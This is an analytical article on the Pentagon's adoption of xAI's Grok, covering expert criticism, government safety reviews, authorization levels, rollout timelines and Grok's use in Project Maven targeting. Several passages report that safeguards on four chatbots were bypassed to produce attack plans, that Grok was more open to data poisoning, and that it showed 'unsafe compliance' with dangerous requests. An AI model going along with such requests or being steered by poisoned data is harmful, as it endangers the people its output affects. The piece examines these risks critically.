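Gary Marcus, a retired New York University psychologist and frequent critic of the AI industry, told NBC News that Grok was "probably the least safe of these systems". He cited its diatribes and the fact that xAI had not released the safety reports that leading developers normally publish, which describe the dangers a model was tested for and the results. The Pentagon could have asked xAI for those results privately, but nobody has reported that it did.

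Josh Wallin, who studies military AI at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, was concerned about Grok doing more routine work, such as summarizing intelligence sources or writing a commander's daily report. He said it might hallucinate, meaning it would present false statements as fact. A false sentence in such a report looks just like the true ones, so the commander's staff would have to check the sources to catch it, and the summary was supposed to save them that work. Every language model hallucinates, so Wallin's point counts against Grok in particular only if Grok does so more than its rivals.

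Khlaaf objected to all four awards. She said that testing and risk assessment usually take much longer than the awards had allowed, and that none of the companies' models would likely meet the usual defense standards for critical work. The Pentagon had also recently halved its operational testing office, which she took as a sign that it wanted faster adoption without the checks in place since the 1980s.

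### The Pentagon's reply

The Pentagon told NBC News in a statement that several frontier models had "produced questionable outputs over the course of their ongoing development". It said that cutting-edge models bring both opportunity and risk, that the risks "did not warrant excluding use of these capabilities" from prototyping, and that it would manage them during the prototype work. In a second statement, it said that each company would need authorization for its models on each government network where they would run.

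Later evidence partly supports the comparison with other models. In November 2026, *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (Dille, 2026) reported that federal investigators had bypassed the safeguards on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. This shows that the safeguards on all four can fail, but not that they fail equally often.

A small prototype award can be a reasonable way to test whether a model is fit for military use. The Pentagon had committed only about $2 million to xAI. Its staff could give Grok and its rivals the same set of past intelligence reports to summarize, count the false claims in each summary, and drop Grok if it did worse. Excluding xAI at the start would have meant judging Grok mainly on public tests and its behavior on a social network. Morgan Plummer of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, told NBC News that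 the department benefits from working with as many organizations as possible.

DefenseScoop noted that experimental projects may not require formal testing or risk assessment, but Khlaaf thought these awards needed both because the Pentagon had said they would address "critical national security challenges". Her demand is too strict for a trial on old data, where nobody acts on the output, but reasonable once somebody does. The argument for a prototype is that the department can test it before deciding whether to use it. That argument doesn't justify giving Grok to three million people, or using it to help choose targets, without good test results first.

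### Warnings inside the government

The Pentagon's National Security Agency (NSA) reviewed several language models in November 2024, eight months before the award, and found security concerns with Grok that it did not find with others, including Claude, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026). The review was classified, and the newspaper relied on unnamed people familiar with it.

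Under President Biden, CDAO declined to pursue any use of Grok, which may be why Parham, its former technical lead, knew of no talks with xAI. The office's concerns included weak safeguards and training data that was hard to trace. It also thought xAI had done too little red teaming (attacking its own system to find flaws).

These judgments predate Grok 3 and Grok 4, which may have better safeguards. That wouldn't mean xAI had started testing its products more thoroughly, and Grok's July 2025 posts suggest that it hadn't.

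The Wall Street Journal also described more recent findings. People who had reviewed Grok for government use said it was more vulnerable than other models to data poisoning, in which someone adds false or slanted material to the data behind a model. A team at GSA, the civilian purchasing agency, reported that Grok's failures went beyond rare cases and reflected "a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations", meaning that without extra safeguards it was too willing to go along with dangerous requests. GSA responded that it had evaluated Grok rigorously and would keep it on its purchasing schedule.

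Matthew Johnson, the Pentagon's chief of responsible AI, led a team that had sent memos up the chain of command about Grok's safety problems. He stepped down in February 2026, partly because he felt safety had become an afterthought in the push to expand AI.

This is the best public evidence against Grok, because several of the findings compare it directly with its rivals. But the public doesn't have the reviewers' figures or know which versions of Grok they tested. Officials also found that Grok was good at imitating an adversary, which is useful in war games. A model that rarely refuses requests may be well suited to that job even if it is badly suited to others.

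### What authorization covers

Before software can run on a Pentagon network, officials must approve it for the kind of data that network handles. The department grades cloud systems by Impact Level. Impact Level 5 (IL5) covers sensitive unclassified data that the government still has to protect, such as some personnel and technical records. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) explained that IL6 covers secret data and that IL7 is a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems.

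Authorization mainly covers security, including who can access the data, where the system stores it, and how well the supplier protects it. It does not establish that the model's answers are true, so Grok could meet every IL5 requirement and still invent a source in an intelligence summary. The Pentagon's promise to seek authorization therefore reasonably addressed worries about leaks, but not Wallin's worry about false statements.

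### Parham's forecast

Parham told NBC News in July 2025 that xAI was "far, far, far, far behind" the other three companies in getting its models to government users. Anthropic and OpenAI had already completed the government's review, which took each of them more than a year, but xAI had not completed it when Parham left in March.

GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI website, offers one test of this forecast. It opened with Gemini on 9 December 2025, according to the Department of War's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025). (The Pentagon has also called itself the Department of War since a 2025 executive order.) The site added both Grok and ChatGPT on 31 August 2026.

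| Model | Added to GenAI.mil | Days after the company's award | Deal for classified networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 9 December 2025 | 148 | April 2026 |
| ChatGPT | 31 August 2026 | 441 | 27 February 2026 |
| Grok | 31 August 2026 | 413 | Reported 23 February 2026 |
| Claude | Not added, after a contract dispute | n/a | In use before February 2026 |

Parham was right that xAI would need a long time. xAI came almost nine months after Google, and its 413 days are close to the "over a year" that he gave for Anthropic and OpenAI. But xAI was on this website no later than OpenAI, and it was there before Anthropic only because of the dispute.

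But GenAI.mil is only one measure. OpenAI's models were already approved for other unclassified uses, and the military was using Claude on classified networks. Grok may also have reached other military systems before GenAI.mil. Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) described it as already available on unclassified military systems in February 2026, but did not specify which ones.

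Grok's launch date may not show how long authorization took. The Pentagon announced an agreement to add Grok on 22 December 2025, aiming for early 2026. In January, Hegseth said it would go live "later this month", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. It did not go live until the end of August, and the department doesn't appear to have explained the delay. ChatGPT was also late, which suggests a cause on the Pentagon's side rather than a problem with Grok alone.

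The Department of War's December plan, described in *The War Department to Expand AI Arsenal on GenAI.mil With xAI*, included "real-time global insights" from X. This was an odd feature to promote, because xAI had blamed posts on X for Grok's behavior in July. The department's August announcement listed reasoning modes, workspaces and reusable "playbooks" but no information from X, so it may have dropped the idea. The suggested uses were modest, such as market research for purchasing staff and supply chain management. GenAI.mil had 1.7 million users by then, but they had come for Gemini, so the number is not evidence of demand for Grok.

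### The move to classified networks

xAI had meanwhile reached an agreement for more sensitive work. On 23 February 2026, Axios reported that the company had signed a deal to let the military use Grok in classified systems. Claude had been the only model available there, and the Pentagon was looking for a possible replacement because Anthropic would not accept use for "all lawful purposes". xAI accepted that standard.

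The timing therefore had more to do with contract terms than with any known test result. Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon AI official now at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told The Wall Street Journal that week that he did not consider Grok and Claude "peers in performance" across all the department's needs.

Senator Warren wrote to Hegseth about the deal on 15 March. Warren (2026) cited the concerns at the NSA, GSA and Johnson's office but took them from The Wall Street Journal, so her letter does not independently confirm them. She also raised the risk of leaks, because hundreds of thousands of private Grok conversations had turned up in Google search results in 2025. Her questions included whether the Pentagon had made xAI fix the problems reviewers found, what would stop Grok from contributing to mistaken targeting, and whether the department had tested and evaluated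 Grok at all. She asked for answers by 30 March. In her July letter about the wider set of classified agreements, Warren complained of the department's "continued refusal to provide Congress or the public with answers".

On 1 May, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies covering IL6 and IL7 networks. The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* named SpaceX, which by then owned xAI, but did not mention xAI. A spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the eight were already under contract while others were still settling the details. The Pentagon did not say when the models would be available or what it would pay.

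In August, the Pentagon named "Starshield AI" as a supplier. This is probably SpaceX's label for xAI's government work, since SpaceX already used the name Starshield for its military satellite business. Neither SpaceX nor the Pentagon seems to have explained the name.

It is still unclear whether any of these steps amended the July 2025 award. The Pentagon described the December and May deals as standalone agreements, and in her March letter Warren treated the classified deal as separate from the $200 million contract. The May group also included companies such as NVIDIA and Oracle, which had no 2025 award to amend. However, OpenAI's classified deal amended its existing contract, and xAI's February deal could have done the same. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon launches Musk’s Grok for military use* (2026) placed the August launch more than a year after a contract with Starshield AI, which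 sounds like the 2025 award, but that doesn't establish that the launch was part of it. The public statements read more naturally as describing separate agreements, though only the contract papers could confirm this.

### Grok in use

The military was using Grok in its targeting system by June 2026. Cameron Stanley, the head of CDAO, confirmed this in a sworn statement for a court case about the gas turbines at an xAI data center. Grok was running in Project Maven, the military's AI-assisted targeting program, according to Space War's *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran*, a report from the news agency AFP. Stanley praised the "greatly increased operational efficiency" that Grok had made possible.

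Accounts differ on how much Grok contributed to the strikes on Iran. AFP quoted Stanley as crediting the Maven system with enabling US forces to hit 2,000 targets within 96 hours. Asia Times applied the same words to Grok. *Trump DOJ supports Musk-owned data center in suit by NAACP* (Kanu, 2026) reported that the Justice Department told the court the military had used Grok to aid those strikes. The war began in late February, days after news of xAI's classified agreement, and the government acknowledged in March that it was still using Claude. If the 96 hours were the first days of the war, Grok had little time to become important.

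Stanley runs the responsible office and swore to his statement, so it is good evidence that the military was using Grok. It is weaker evidence that Grok worked well, because the government was trying to protect the data center's power supply and had a strong reason to stress the model's value. The government also called Grok one of only three models suitable for "mission-critical operations" on secret and top-secret networks, but published no results to support that.

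Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in September that Maven users found Grok "way faster" than ChatGPT and Claude, as Vincent reported. Speed helps when targets move, but a fast model can also make mistakes faster than people can check them. Michael gave no error rates, and he was defending the department's decision to replace Claude.

By early December 2026, no public test appeared to have measured Grok's accuracy on military work, and no incident involving Grok on a military network was publicly known. The lack of known incidents offers little reassurance, because the most serious ones would probably be classified. The Pentagon may have useful results, since its 2025 agreements provided for testing models on military tasks, but outsiders may find such information harder to get. In November, Vincent (2026) reported in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger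 after Trump-ordered rebrand* that CDAO had become the Super Intelligence Office, and that experts were urging it to share more with the public, as CDAO used to.
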